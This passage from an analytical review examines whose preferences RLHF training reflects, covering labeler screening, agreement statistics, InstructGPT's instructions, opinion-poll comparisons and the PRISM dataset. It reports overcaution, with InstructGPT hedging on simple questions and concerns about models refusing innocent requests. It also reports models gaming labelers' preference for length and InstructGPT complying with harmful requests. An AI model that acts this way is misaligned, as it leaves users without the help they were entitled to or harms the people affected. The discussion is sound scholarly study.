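In the 2019 study, an author and a labeler agreed about summaries less often than two labelers did. In the 2020 study, a researcher and a labeler agreed at least as often as two researchers did, allowing for the margins of error. The 2019 labelers seem to have had a separate standard, but the 2020 figures show no sign of one.

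The 77% applies to one favourable set of comparisons. Across the whole training set, the researchers estimated that labelers agreed with them 73% of the time (±3). The rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers' agreement with each other also varied, rising to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so "our judgments" were partly the result of discussion.

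### What a majority of three could and could not fix

Individual labelers were inconsistent, so Stiennon and colleagues tested pooling their answers. On pairs that enough people had judged, taking the most common answer among three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

One would expect a larger gain if labelers erred independently. When each labeler has a 72% chance of matching the researcher, the majority matches if all three do or if exactly two do:

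0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.373 + 0.435 ≈ 0.81.

So independent errors would give about 81%, a gain of nine points, but the researchers measured a gain of five. The gap could have a few causes.

Some pairs are harder to judge than others. If labelers matched the researcher 90% of the time on half the pairs and 54% on the other half, they would still average 72%, but a majority of three would match on 97% of the easy pairs and only 56% of the hard ones, or 77% overall. Real comparisons vary this much. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries on which judges split 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman worried about crying in front of her future mother-in-law while shopping for a wedding dress. Four labelers chose a summary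 that covered more of her situation but got something wrong, and three chose an accurate one that missed most of the story.

The researchers were also inconsistent. If every pair has an answer that fits their common standard, and each researcher sometimes departs from it at random, two researchers will agree 73% of the time when each gives the standard answer about 84% of the time. Even a perfect labeler would then match a given researcher on only about 84% of pairs, and the prediction for a majority of three would fall from 81% to about 78%. That nearly closes the gap, though the estimate is rough because the 73% comes from a different set of comparisons.

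Finally, the labelers might have shared a taste that the researchers lacked, as the 2019 labelers apparently did for copying, and voting would not remove it. However, uneven difficulty or the researchers' own inconsistency would be enough to explain the 77%, so the figure is not evidence of a shared taste.

All these percentages measure agreement with the researcher's choice, so if three labelers notice an ambiguity that the researcher missed, all three are counted as wrong. On the baseline model's summaries, the combined choice of a larger pool of labelers matched a researcher 84% of the time (±3), more often than a second researcher did. Pooling probably cancelled individual quirks and left the standard that the labelers had learned in training. The researchers rarely pooled labels for the training data, though, because a single label per comparison let them cover more summaries for the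 same money.

### The winners, the judges and the people who wrote the posts

Labelers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to the reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate reference summaries, the figure was 43%. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was 70%.

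Part of that success came from length. OpenAI reported that its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models learned to write summaries of the maximum length allowed. After the researchers adjusted for length, the 70% fell to 65%. The instructions included concision, but only fifth in a list of six, so it is hard to say whether the models had learned the labelers' taste or the researchers' ranking. Stiennon and colleagues called the decision on how to trade length against coverage "arbitrary".

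Using labelers from the same pool for training and evaluation remained a problem. A commenter on a forum post also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback* pointed out that a model tuned to someone's choices will please that person more than a model that was not. Stiennon and colleagues could partly answer this, because labelers in the main evaluation agreed with researchers 73% of the time, which makes it unlikely that the model was merely exploiting careless labelers. But the researchers had selected and trained those labelers to agree with them, so the agreement rate cannot show that anyone outside the project would have liked the summaries.

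The reference summaries that lost were "TL;DRs" (short for "too long; didn't read"), which Reddit users outside the project had written to sum up their own posts. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about a first date at the beach. His own summary describes him as terrified, while the model's calls him a bit nervous and excited, which is closer to the wording of the post. A labeler who checks the summary against the post would reasonably prefer the model's version, but the poster might feel that "terrified" was the right word.

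The posters did not judge the summaries themselves. OpenAI told labelers to consider the purpose and style of the post, so the posters' aims counted to the extent that a labeler could guess them. A TL;DR is not necessarily the ideal summary, because many are carelessly written and posters, who already know the whole story, are poor judges of what a stranger will understand. But posters are the best judges of what they meant to convey. The result therefore shows that OpenAI's labelers usually preferred the model's summaries to the posters' own, but not that the posters would have.

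Stiennon and colleagues also published the results of a voluntary, anonymous survey answered by 21 of the 80 contractors who worked as labelers. Of the respondents, about 62% were women, 43% were white and two-thirds were under 40. Nobody was 60 or older, and more than 80% had at least an undergraduate degree. Among those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The researchers shared these figures for transparency and did not present the group as a sample of the public. The labelers' backgrounds probably mattered less than they would in a poll, because the procedure was meant to make every labeler choose as a researcher would.

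### "The designer's preferences" and the gold standard

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the main motivation for their research was the benefit of "aligning machine learning algorithms with the designer's preferences". This is a more exact description of the target than most of the founding papers gave, and it fits what the team did. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote more loosely of "human preferences" and "what humans care about".

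They moved between these descriptions by assuming a well-meaning designer. Their example was YouTube, whose recommendations promoted click-bait because the system optimized a crude stand-in for what its designers intended. They suggested that learning directly from people's preferences might make such systems better for human well-being. That may be true if the designer wants viewers to be well, but a designer who only wants them to keep watching could use the same method. The researchers acknowledged that malicious actors could also use it to train manipulative models.

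In the same discussion, however, they said it was "likely not appropriate to use researcher labels as the 'gold standard'" on tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. They wanted members of affected groups to help define good behaviour and to work as labelers. OpenAI similarly said that the method can train a model toward a well-defined idea of good behaviour but cannot determine what that idea should be.

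The warning is consistent with using the researchers' standard for summaries if deciding what makes a good summary is "fairly straightforward", as Stiennon and colleagues put it. That seems optimistic given their own data, in which the researchers disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the baseline comparisons, and they describe the choices in the appendix as "quite difficult and subjective". A better defence is that someone had to decide how much to value brevity, and a poor decision would have harmed almost nobody.

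For a more contested task, hiring labelers from affected groups would achieve little if the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The onboarding would reject those who disagreed too often with the researchers and teach the others to answer as the researchers did, so a more diverse group would produce much the same reward model. The paper also recommends giving affected groups a role in defining good behaviour, which would change the result, but it does not explain how to arrange this.

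Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, extended the approach to whole books by having a model summarize short passages and then summarize the summaries. They used many of the same labelers and trained them similarly. They instructed labelers in writing to look for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and to judge each summary by how well it used its length, which counteracted the earlier preference for long summaries. They also favoured describing larger themes over listing events, but let labelers decide how much this mattered. Readers can disagree sharply on that point. A commenter on the forum post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* called OpenAI's book summaries extremely accurate but "not what the book is about", because the summary of *Frankenstein* followed the plot and missed the moral.

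Wu and colleagues restated the earlier warning as a question: "what or who should we align our models to?" They thought it was relatively easy to answer for summaries but would become harder for more complex tasks, where people might disagree about what a model should do.

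## Whom did the InstructGPT paper say it was aligning to?

Wu and colleagues' question about what or whom to align models to became harder to avoid when OpenAI began training on its customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to make GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI was then selling access to, follow instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Customers wanted stories, advertisements, translations and book recommendations, so the researchers could not rely on a single standard of quality as they had for summaries.

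Leike and colleagues had set aside the question of whose preferences to follow. Ouyang and colleagues addressed it in a section of the InstructGPT paper titled "Who are we aligning to?", where they named several groups. They also named targets in the abstract, introduction and discussion, and these differ.

### The paper's answers

In the abstract, the researchers first describe their aim as aligning language models "with user intent", but in the last sentence they write "human intent" instead.

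The introduction borrows Leike and colleagues' definition of alignment, which is to act in accordance with the user's intention. It counts both the explicit intention that the model follow instructions and implicit intentions, such as that it stay truthful and avoid being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. Most people who ask a question do want a true answer, even if they don't say so. But someone who asks for a cruel joke about a minority has no unspoken wish for a harmless one, so in that case the requirement to avoid harm has to come from somebody other than the user.

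Later in the introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that the preferences that shaped the model came from "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and they do not claim to have captured "human values" more broadly.

The InstructGPT paper covers this most fully in its section on whom the researchers were aligning to. It lists labelers first, because they produce the data. The researchers are second, "and thus by proxy" OpenAI, because they write the guidelines and answer questions about difficult cases. Customers are third, because their prompts determine what the model trains on, which "in some cases" also brings in what customers' end users value. The researchers caution that OpenAI's customers do not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone affected by them. They also acknowledge that the labelers' preferences depended on the instructions,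 who gave them, and the fact that this was a paid job.

The researchers also say they align to "the inferred user intention for simplicity" when discussing Gabriel's distinctions between instructions, intentions and values. They describe their aim as training models to do what "a given set of humans" want in their remarks on broader impacts.

Most of these answers are compatible. InstructGPT's labelers could be looking for the user's intention under the researchers' rules, much as a judge decides what a dead person's will meant under rules that somebody else wrote. The answers conflict when the labelers and researchers add requirements of their own to what the user wanted, as they did for harmful requests.

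Ouyang and colleagues claim only to show that their technique can align a model to a specific "human reference group" for a specific application. They say they are not claiming that researchers, labelers or customers are "the right source of preferences". They think no system could satisfy everyone's preferences at once, and suggest training models that different groups could adapt to their own values. Their disclaimer is about who should have a say, so it doesn't settle how much say each group actually had, which depends on what each group did.

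### How OpenAI chose its labelers

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Candidates went through four checks:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers collected prompts and responses, some of which could arouse strong negative feelings because they were, for example, toxic, sexual, violent or political. They labeled these themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
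- **Ranking.** Candidates ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- **Writing.** Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Self-assessment.** Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

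The cutoffs were 75% agreement on each of the first two checks and an average grade of 6 out of 7 on the third. These were "soft", and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results.

On three of the four checks, candidates did well by matching the researchers' answers or getting high grades from them. This fits poorly with the aim of finding people who were sensitive to many groups' preferences. A candidate who recognized a slur against her own community that the researchers had missed would have lost a point, even though the test was meant to find people like her. The self-assessment partly made up for this. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates which groups they could judge for, but they still had to do well on the other checks.

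Coyne calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat", because the researchers wanted labelers who would reproduce their judgement but also wanted knowledge they might lack themselves. He considers it a minor case. His framework makes an exception for designers who prefer to follow another group's view, and one could argue that it applies here, since a team that wants to avoid offending people may sensibly look for labelers who know more about what offends them. Coyne does not think the choice works as a mixture of the two roles, and the answer key supports him, because members of other groups should have written the answers if the researchers had wanted to defer to those groups about what was offensive.

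It is hard to say how strict the 75% cutoff for rankings was. In the 2020 summarization study, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, so a typical researcher would have fallen slightly short if the screening comparisons had been equally difficult. But those comparisons may have been easier, or the detailed instructions may have determined more of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many candidates failed, so it is unclear how many people with different tastes the screening removed.

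The labelers who passed the screening test were not interchangeable, since they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts, or about 830 per labeler if 40 people shared them equally. Each person would then have supplied 2.5% of the rankings, and most comparisons were judged by only one person.

The researchers kept the team of labelers small because it was easier to communicate closely with a few people working full-time. That helped them pass on their own standard, but it also meant drawing on fewer people's knowledge and tastes.

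### Who the labelers were

Ouyang and colleagues describe their labelers as mostly English-speaking people "living in the United States or Southeast Asia". Nineteen labelers answered the team's voluntary, anonymous survey, and the results differ somewhat from this description.

Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe accounted for 5% each. These percentages fit 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person of each other nationality. Bangladesh is in South Asia, so only the Filipinos and Americans, seven of the 18, had a nationality that matches the description in the text.

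The survey's question about ethnicity may explain the mismatch. Ten of the 19 respondents identified as Southeast Asian, although only four were Filipino. The published answers include "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern" but no category for South Asians, so the Bangladeshi respondents may have chosen "Southeast Asian" as the closest option. The description could also be accurate, since nationality is different from residence and the 20 or so labelers who did not respond might have been mostly American or Filipino.

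*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how AI developers choose values and collect data, adds to the confusion by describing the labelers as based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%). The first figure comes from the question about ethnicity and the second from the question about nationality, so neither shows where the labelers lived.

In the survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% of respondents were American, so the American share seems to have fallen a good deal by the time of InstructGPT, although both surveys were small. About three-quarters of the InstructGPT respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

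Ouyang and colleagues say that their labelers do not represent the people who will use the models or be affected by them. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, developers might give more weight to labelers from that minority. That would have been difficult with a team this small. Two of the survey's respondents identified as Black, and none as Middle Eastern or Indigenous. Giving more weight to the two Black respondents' choices would have made them stand in for a very large and varied population, and some groups may have had no labelers at all.

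### What the researchers told them

As in the summarization study, the researchers trained the labelers, gave them written instructions and ran a chat room for them. They revised the instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing and partly because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure.

In the published excerpt from the final evaluation instructions, the researchers ask labelers to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and explain each word with examples. Helpful outputs follow the user's intention, use clear language, don't ramble, and answer the question the person meant to ask even if they phrased it badly. They also avoid assuming that the user is American, so "football" should not mean American football. This rule is reasonable for a product sold around the world, but it can conflict with the user's intention, because an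 American customer who types "football" probably means American football. The researchers had decided in advance how labelers should read an ambiguous word, regardless of who wrote it.

The researchers told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting uncertainty, and this instruction seems to have visibly affected the finished model. When they asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, though the researchers note that the pumpkin would very probably explode. They suspect that the model hedges too much partly because labelers followed the instruction and the reward model learned to favor hedging as a result. They did not test this by training a second model without the instruction. If they are right, users got vague answers to simple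 questions partly because of a preference the researchers had introduced.

For borderline cases, the researchers gave labelers the guiding principle of asking themselves which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". Labelers could answer from their own preferences, but for a situation that the researchers chose. They also marked whether each output would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

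A customer assistant is a sensible model for answering questions but a poor one for some of the other things customers wanted. One of the paper's illustrative prompts, which the researchers invented to resemble real ones, describes a chatbot called Marv that answers reluctantly and with sarcasm. Few people would want a sarcastic customer assistant, so a labeler who applied the test literally might have chosen a politer reply than the customer wanted. The instruction to follow the user's intention favored the sarcastic reply, and labelers had to use their judgement.

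Coyne argues that instructions like these leave labelers unsure whose standard to apply. A labeler deciding whether an output is harmless could go by company policy, the standards of some community or her own view. If labelers choose differently, the reward model learns a mixture of standards. Coyne calls this "fragmentation" and suggests it may partly explain why labelers so often disagree.

In a survey of 19 labelers about the work, 58% strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what to do, and the other 42% agreed. This is weak evidence against Coyne, because people can each feel sure of an instruction and still understand it differently. He also thinks labelers might be unable to put the problem into words. A better test would be to give several labelers the same sensitive examples and ask whose standard they had used.

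### What customers contributed

Customers supplied most of the prompts and none of the rankings. The counts of training prompts vary greatly by stage.

| Stage of training | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Who produced or judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 11,295 | 1,430 (11%) | Labelers wrote them |
| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 (80%) | Labelers ranked the model's responses |
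| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 (100%) | The reward model scored the model's responses |

Labelers wrote most of the prompts for the first stage because customers would not send many instructions until OpenAI had a model that could follow them. For some prompts, labelers invented any task they liked. For others, they wrote an instruction with several example questions and answers. The researchers made several training prompts from each of these instructions by choosing different examples, so the 11,295 prompts came from a smaller number of separate ideas.

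Labelers based a third kind of prompt on the uses people had described when they applied for access to the API. To protect the applicants' privacy, one labeler reduced a list of applications to vague general tasks, and other labelers wrote prompts from those tasks. The applicants' plans therefore reached the model only through one labeler's summary and another's guess at what a request might look like.

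The 11% somewhat understates the customers' part in the first stage. Labelers wrote all the example answers, but their answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 38 for answers to labelers' prompts. Answers to customers' prompts therefore made up about 22% of the total length.

By the last stage of training, every prompt came from a customer. Customers therefore influenced what InstructGPT became good at, because a model gets better at the kinds of request it is trained on. Labelers classified about 46% of the customer prompts collected for the reward model as requests for a piece of writing and another 11% as requests for ideas. Customers had at most an indirect influence on what counted as a good response, because labelers judged the responses by the researchers' criteria.

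Ouyang and colleagues report that customers contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each to the reward model's training set. This implies roughly 5,000 customers, over a hundred times the number of people who ranked the model's outputs. The researchers also limited each customer to about 200 prompts, so that none could supply more than about 0.6% of the prompts for reinforcement learning.

These customers were not representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people to the API from a waitlist that began with names provided by its own employees. The researchers acknowledge that this biased the group "toward our own networks". In its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said that the preferences implicit in its API policies also influenced training.

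The researchers used only prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. They left out data from customers' live products because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground, where an alert warned customers that OpenAI might train on what they typed. This excluded most of what end users wrote, since their words could enter the training data only if a customer copied them into the Playground. Otherwise, the researchers trained the model on what customers imagined their users might ask.

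Customers can also want something that is bad for their users. The researchers' example is a customer who wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. Labelers could not have noticed this, because they saw the prompt without knowing what product it was for.

### Guessing what a stranger meant

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to do their best to infer the intention of whoever wrote the prompt, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. In Leike and colleagues' version of alignment, users gave the feedback and so could judge by their own intentions, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had only the text. The researchers recognize that labelers could misjudge what the user wanted.

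For many prompts, it hardly matters whose preferences are used. If a customer asks for all the course titles in a table, the customer, labeler and researcher will agree on a good answer. But another of the illustrative prompts asks for ten science fiction books to read next. A labeler can check that the books exist and are science fiction, but she cannot know what this reader has already read or enjoys, so her own taste will probably influence her choice.

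Another example prompt describes a conversation with a helpful and very friendly AI assistant and ends with a person asking to cancel a subscription. A developer testing a chatbot probably wrote it, so labelers were supposed to infer the developer's intention. The developer might want the assistant to offer a discount first to keep the customer. The word "user" could refer to the developer or to the person cancelling, and labelers could not tell from the prompt which reply the developer would prefer.

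Labelers marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as ambiguous. The true share of misunderstood prompts could be higher, because a labeler who confidently misreads a request won't mark it, or lower, because a labeler may correctly guess what an ambiguous prompt means. The researchers had no good way to find out, because their main measure of success was labelers' ratings of the outputs. If labelers tended to misread a type of request in the same way, a model that shared their misreading would have scored better.

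A later study of other systems, *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), took requests that left out important details and added invented context, written as follow-up questions and answers. Evaluators agreed more often when they had this context, and the share of comparisons that each model won changed substantially. Some of the disagreement among InstructGPT's labelers may therefore have come from different guesses about the user rather than different ideas of a good answer.

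*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared outsiders' ratings of search conversations with ratings from the users themselves. In about a third of the conversations and individual turns, the user agreed with the minority of outside labelers. The figure does not apply directly to InstructGPT, because ranking responses to a prompt is a different task from rating satisfaction with a search. But it suggests that hiring more labelers per comparison, which would have made InstructGPT's data more consistent, would not necessarily have brought the data closer to what users wanted.

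### "What we really care about"

Helpfulness to the user can conflict with truthfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers changed their instructions to labelers on how to resolve such conflicts. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

Suppose a customer asks for a convincing article claiming that a safe medicine causes blindness. One response is a fluent article making that claim, and the other explains that the claim is false. A labeler following the training priorities should prefer the article, so the reward model learns to give it a high score. The researchers thus trained the model to produce responses like the article, even though their evaluation priorities favored the explanation.

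Ouyang and colleagues had practical reasons for not putting harmlessness first in training. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and they wanted to leave the difficult decisions about refusals to later work. Whether a model should refuse can depend on how the customer will use the output. For instance, toxic text is harmful in a public chatbot but useful to someone building a filter to detect it. The researchers also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests, and they hoped customers would eventually be able to adjust what it refused.

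The evaluation rule let labelers favour a more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan, therapy or medical advice. If two outputs were similarly helpful but had different faults, labelers were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an end user. The instructions define end users as the people most affected by the task, so those people did get some explicit consideration, though in the instructions for grading the finished models.

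The "we" in "what we really care about" most naturally means the researchers and, through them, OpenAI. It cannot mean all the users, since the customer in the example wants the false article. It is also unlikely to mean the labelers. The researchers hired one team to produce the training data and carry out the main evaluations, and asked it to apply one order of priorities for the first job and the opposite order for the second. If the labelers had been choosing by their own values, new instructions would not have changed which output they preferred. "We" could mean people in general, many of whom would probably agree that truth and safety should usually come first, but nobody had asked them.

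The change of priorities is stronger evidence of the researchers' control than the hiring cutoffs, which could simply have removed careless candidates. Whether a user's wishes outweigh the truth or somebody else's safety is a question of values, and the researchers could reverse the answer by rewriting the instructions.

Coyne treats InstructGPT as a case of labelers extending the researchers' judgement, and he is right that the researchers set the standard. In training, the labelers applied the researchers' view of how to serve customers, which was largely to do what the user seemed to want, even when that was harmful. "User intent" therefore has a firmer basis than the hiring procedure alone would suggest.

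Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of the InstructGPT models is that they usually follow the user's instructions, even when this could cause harm in the real world. When InstructGPT was explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. This counts as success only if the target is the user's intention and excludes the people whom the text insults.

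Earlier in the project, the researchers asked labelers to judge whether each output was potentially harmful. They stopped because labelers had to speculate too much about how customers would use the output. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class, contained violent content or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. Labelers could answer most of these from the text alone, but without knowing who would eventually read it, they had little chance of judging what those readers would have wanted.

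## Did the trained models reflect anyone beyond the people who labeled?

The labelers who did the main evaluations of InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, an arrangement that Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous in 2019. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran two more checks, and other researchers later compared language models with much larger groups of people.

### OpenAI's own tests

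In the main evaluation, labelers compared outputs from the largest InstructGPT model with outputs from a GPT-3 model of the same size, 175 billion parameters. The prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3), but the figure fell to 71% (±4) when the researchers put a passage before each prompt to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two researchers had competed to write that passage, and the winning entry was the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model, so even this stronger version of GPT-3 was tuned to the labelers' taste.

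Much of the 85% probably reflects differences that almost any reader would notice. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers picked this prompt as an illustration, but labelers also found that GPT-3 failed to attempt the right task more often than InstructGPT did.

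For the first check, the researchers hired *held-out labelers*, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and produced no training data. These labelers ranked the models much as the training labelers had. They also agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the training labelers. If the screening had selected people with an unusual shared taste, the training labelers would probably have agreed with each other more than the held-out labelers did, and the held-out labelers would probably have liked InstructGPT less. Neither happened, which is evidence that the model appealed to people beyond the 40 or so labelers who produced its training data.

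However, similar win rates can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose GPT-3 fails outright on 70% of prompts, so everyone picks InstructGPT, and the choice on the other 30% depends on taste. Two groups could make opposite choices on every one of those remaining prompts, but if each picked InstructGPT half the time, its win rate would be 85% with both groups. The test therefore shows that other freelancers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but not that they would have trained the same model.

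The second check tested individual choices, so it could detect some of this disagreement. The researchers split their training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The reward models predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of choices by labelers in the groups they had trained on and 69.6% (±0.9) of choices by labelers in the held-out group. Guessing would give 50%, so their advantage over chance was about seven-eighths as large for the held-out labelers. Two labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward models could hardly have done much better. They had evidently learned a standard that the labelers shared.

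That standard could still have been the researchers' own. All five groups came from a pool that OpenAI had screened for agreement with its researchers, and they worked from the same instructions. The split may also have hidden differences within the pool. The researchers don't mention sorting labelers by background, and if they didn't, each group would have contained a similar mix of people. Any difference in taste between the Filipino and American labelers would then have been present in both the training groups and the test group, so it would not have caused accuracy to drop from one to the other.

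Ouyang and colleagues didn't use either check to ask customers, end users or people whom an output might harm which answer they preferred. Most comparisons were labeled by only one person, so the researchers usually couldn't see which prompts even their own labelers disagreed on. They acknowledged that more work was needed to learn how the models performed for broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree.

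### Comparing models with opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the distribution of answers from the whole public and from each of 60 demographic groups.

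Their score for a question with N possible answers is

1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement along the answer scale that would turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the scale has four steps, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone polled answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

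Each of the 60 groups matched the overall public better than any of the models did. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model without feedback training, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
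| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

In this study, text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less closely than the earlier davinci did, though the drop was smallest for liberals. The ranking of groups also changed: davinci came closest to moderates and poorer people, and text-davinci-003 to liberals and richer people. People often cite the study as showing that feedback training moved models towards liberal, wealthy and educated people, but that is true only of the ranking.

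Part of the fall occurred not because text-davinci-003 took sides but because it put more than 99% of its probability on one answer to most questions, whereas people in any group disagree among themselves. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no real group of Democrats would. If 60% of liberals answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that always says yes scores 0.6 with liberals, and one that chooses yes or no with equal probability scores 0.9, even though the first always agrees with the liberal majority. To check for this effect, Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with each group's most common answers, and found that text-davinci-003 came close to the typical answers of liberals and moderates.

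One would expect this if the last stage of RLHF turns a modest majority among labelers into near-certainty, as it does in Liu and colleagues' idealized solution. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI-generated survey respondents still tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

### Did the lean come from the labelers?

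Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the labelers in the InstructGPT survey, who were mostly young and had degrees. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly, and that survey included almost no one in that age group. The researchers did not conclude that they had recovered the labelers' opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed who labeled the data for its commercial models.

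Their caution was justified. The InstructGPT survey did not ask about politics or income, and a group of freelancers that included many Filipinos and Bangladeshis is an odd match for Americans earning over $100,000. The researchers' instructions could have produced the same lean, for example by telling labelers to mark down anything that denigrated a protected class. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training, because the models were separate commercial releases that probably differed in other ways too. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no such shift and behaved much like the models without feedback training, so using human feedback does not automatically produce the shift seen in OpenAI's models.

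The models' lean also varied by subject. Text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of liberals overall but closer to those of conservatives on religion. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a particular group, the match usually improved a little, but none of the gaps between groups disappeared.

Multiple-choice polls are an artificial test, and a model that picks "strongly agree" when forced to choose may write something more balanced in conversation. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models changed their answers when researchers reworded a question. But Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompt formats and answer orders and got similar results. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reran their test and found that GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, was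 still closer to Democrats (0.709) than to Republicans (0.662).

### Letting the person who asked be the judge

InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what a stranger wanted. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, avoided this by having people judge answers to their own questions. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. Each participant held several conversations, some on any subject and others on their values or a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what made a reply good, which is nearly the reverse of InstructGPT's procedure. PRISM's ratings come much closer than InstructGPT's to recording what users themselves like.

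The ranking of the models depended on who was judging. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while Llama's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia and Google's PaLM 2 four places lower among those in the United States. Some of this may be chance, because even random samples of 100 participants often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. But differences in topic can't fully explain the variation, because people still differed over the answers when Kirk and colleagues looked at groups of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?"

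Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew panels from their US and UK samples, let each panel pick its favourite model, and measured how much everybody else liked that model. Panels of 10 or 20 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the wider group rated poorly. In the US sample, all-male panels made worse choices for the population than mixed panels. All-white panels appeared to make slightly better choices for the population on average than representative panels, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

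InstructGPT's team of about 40 labelers falls within the range of panel sizes that Kirk and colleagues tried. The comparison is loose, because those panels chose among finished models by personal taste, while OpenAI's labelers shaped one model under instructions. Those instructions may have protected users from some of the labelers' quirks by replacing them with the researchers' judgement.

No model in PRISM was the top choice of a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model was the participant's top choice 45% of the time when it appeared, well above the 25% or so expected by chance, since participants usually saw four replies. This supports Ouyang and colleagues' view that no single system could satisfy everyone, although PRISM probably overstates how much people disagree in ordinary use, because its design steered participants towards controversial subjects. The participants were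 also English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated.

User ratings leave out the preferences of everyone else. Participants marked down replies in which a model refused to engage and, to a lesser extent, replies with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." But a refusal can protect other people even when it annoys the user.

### Choosing from a narrow menu

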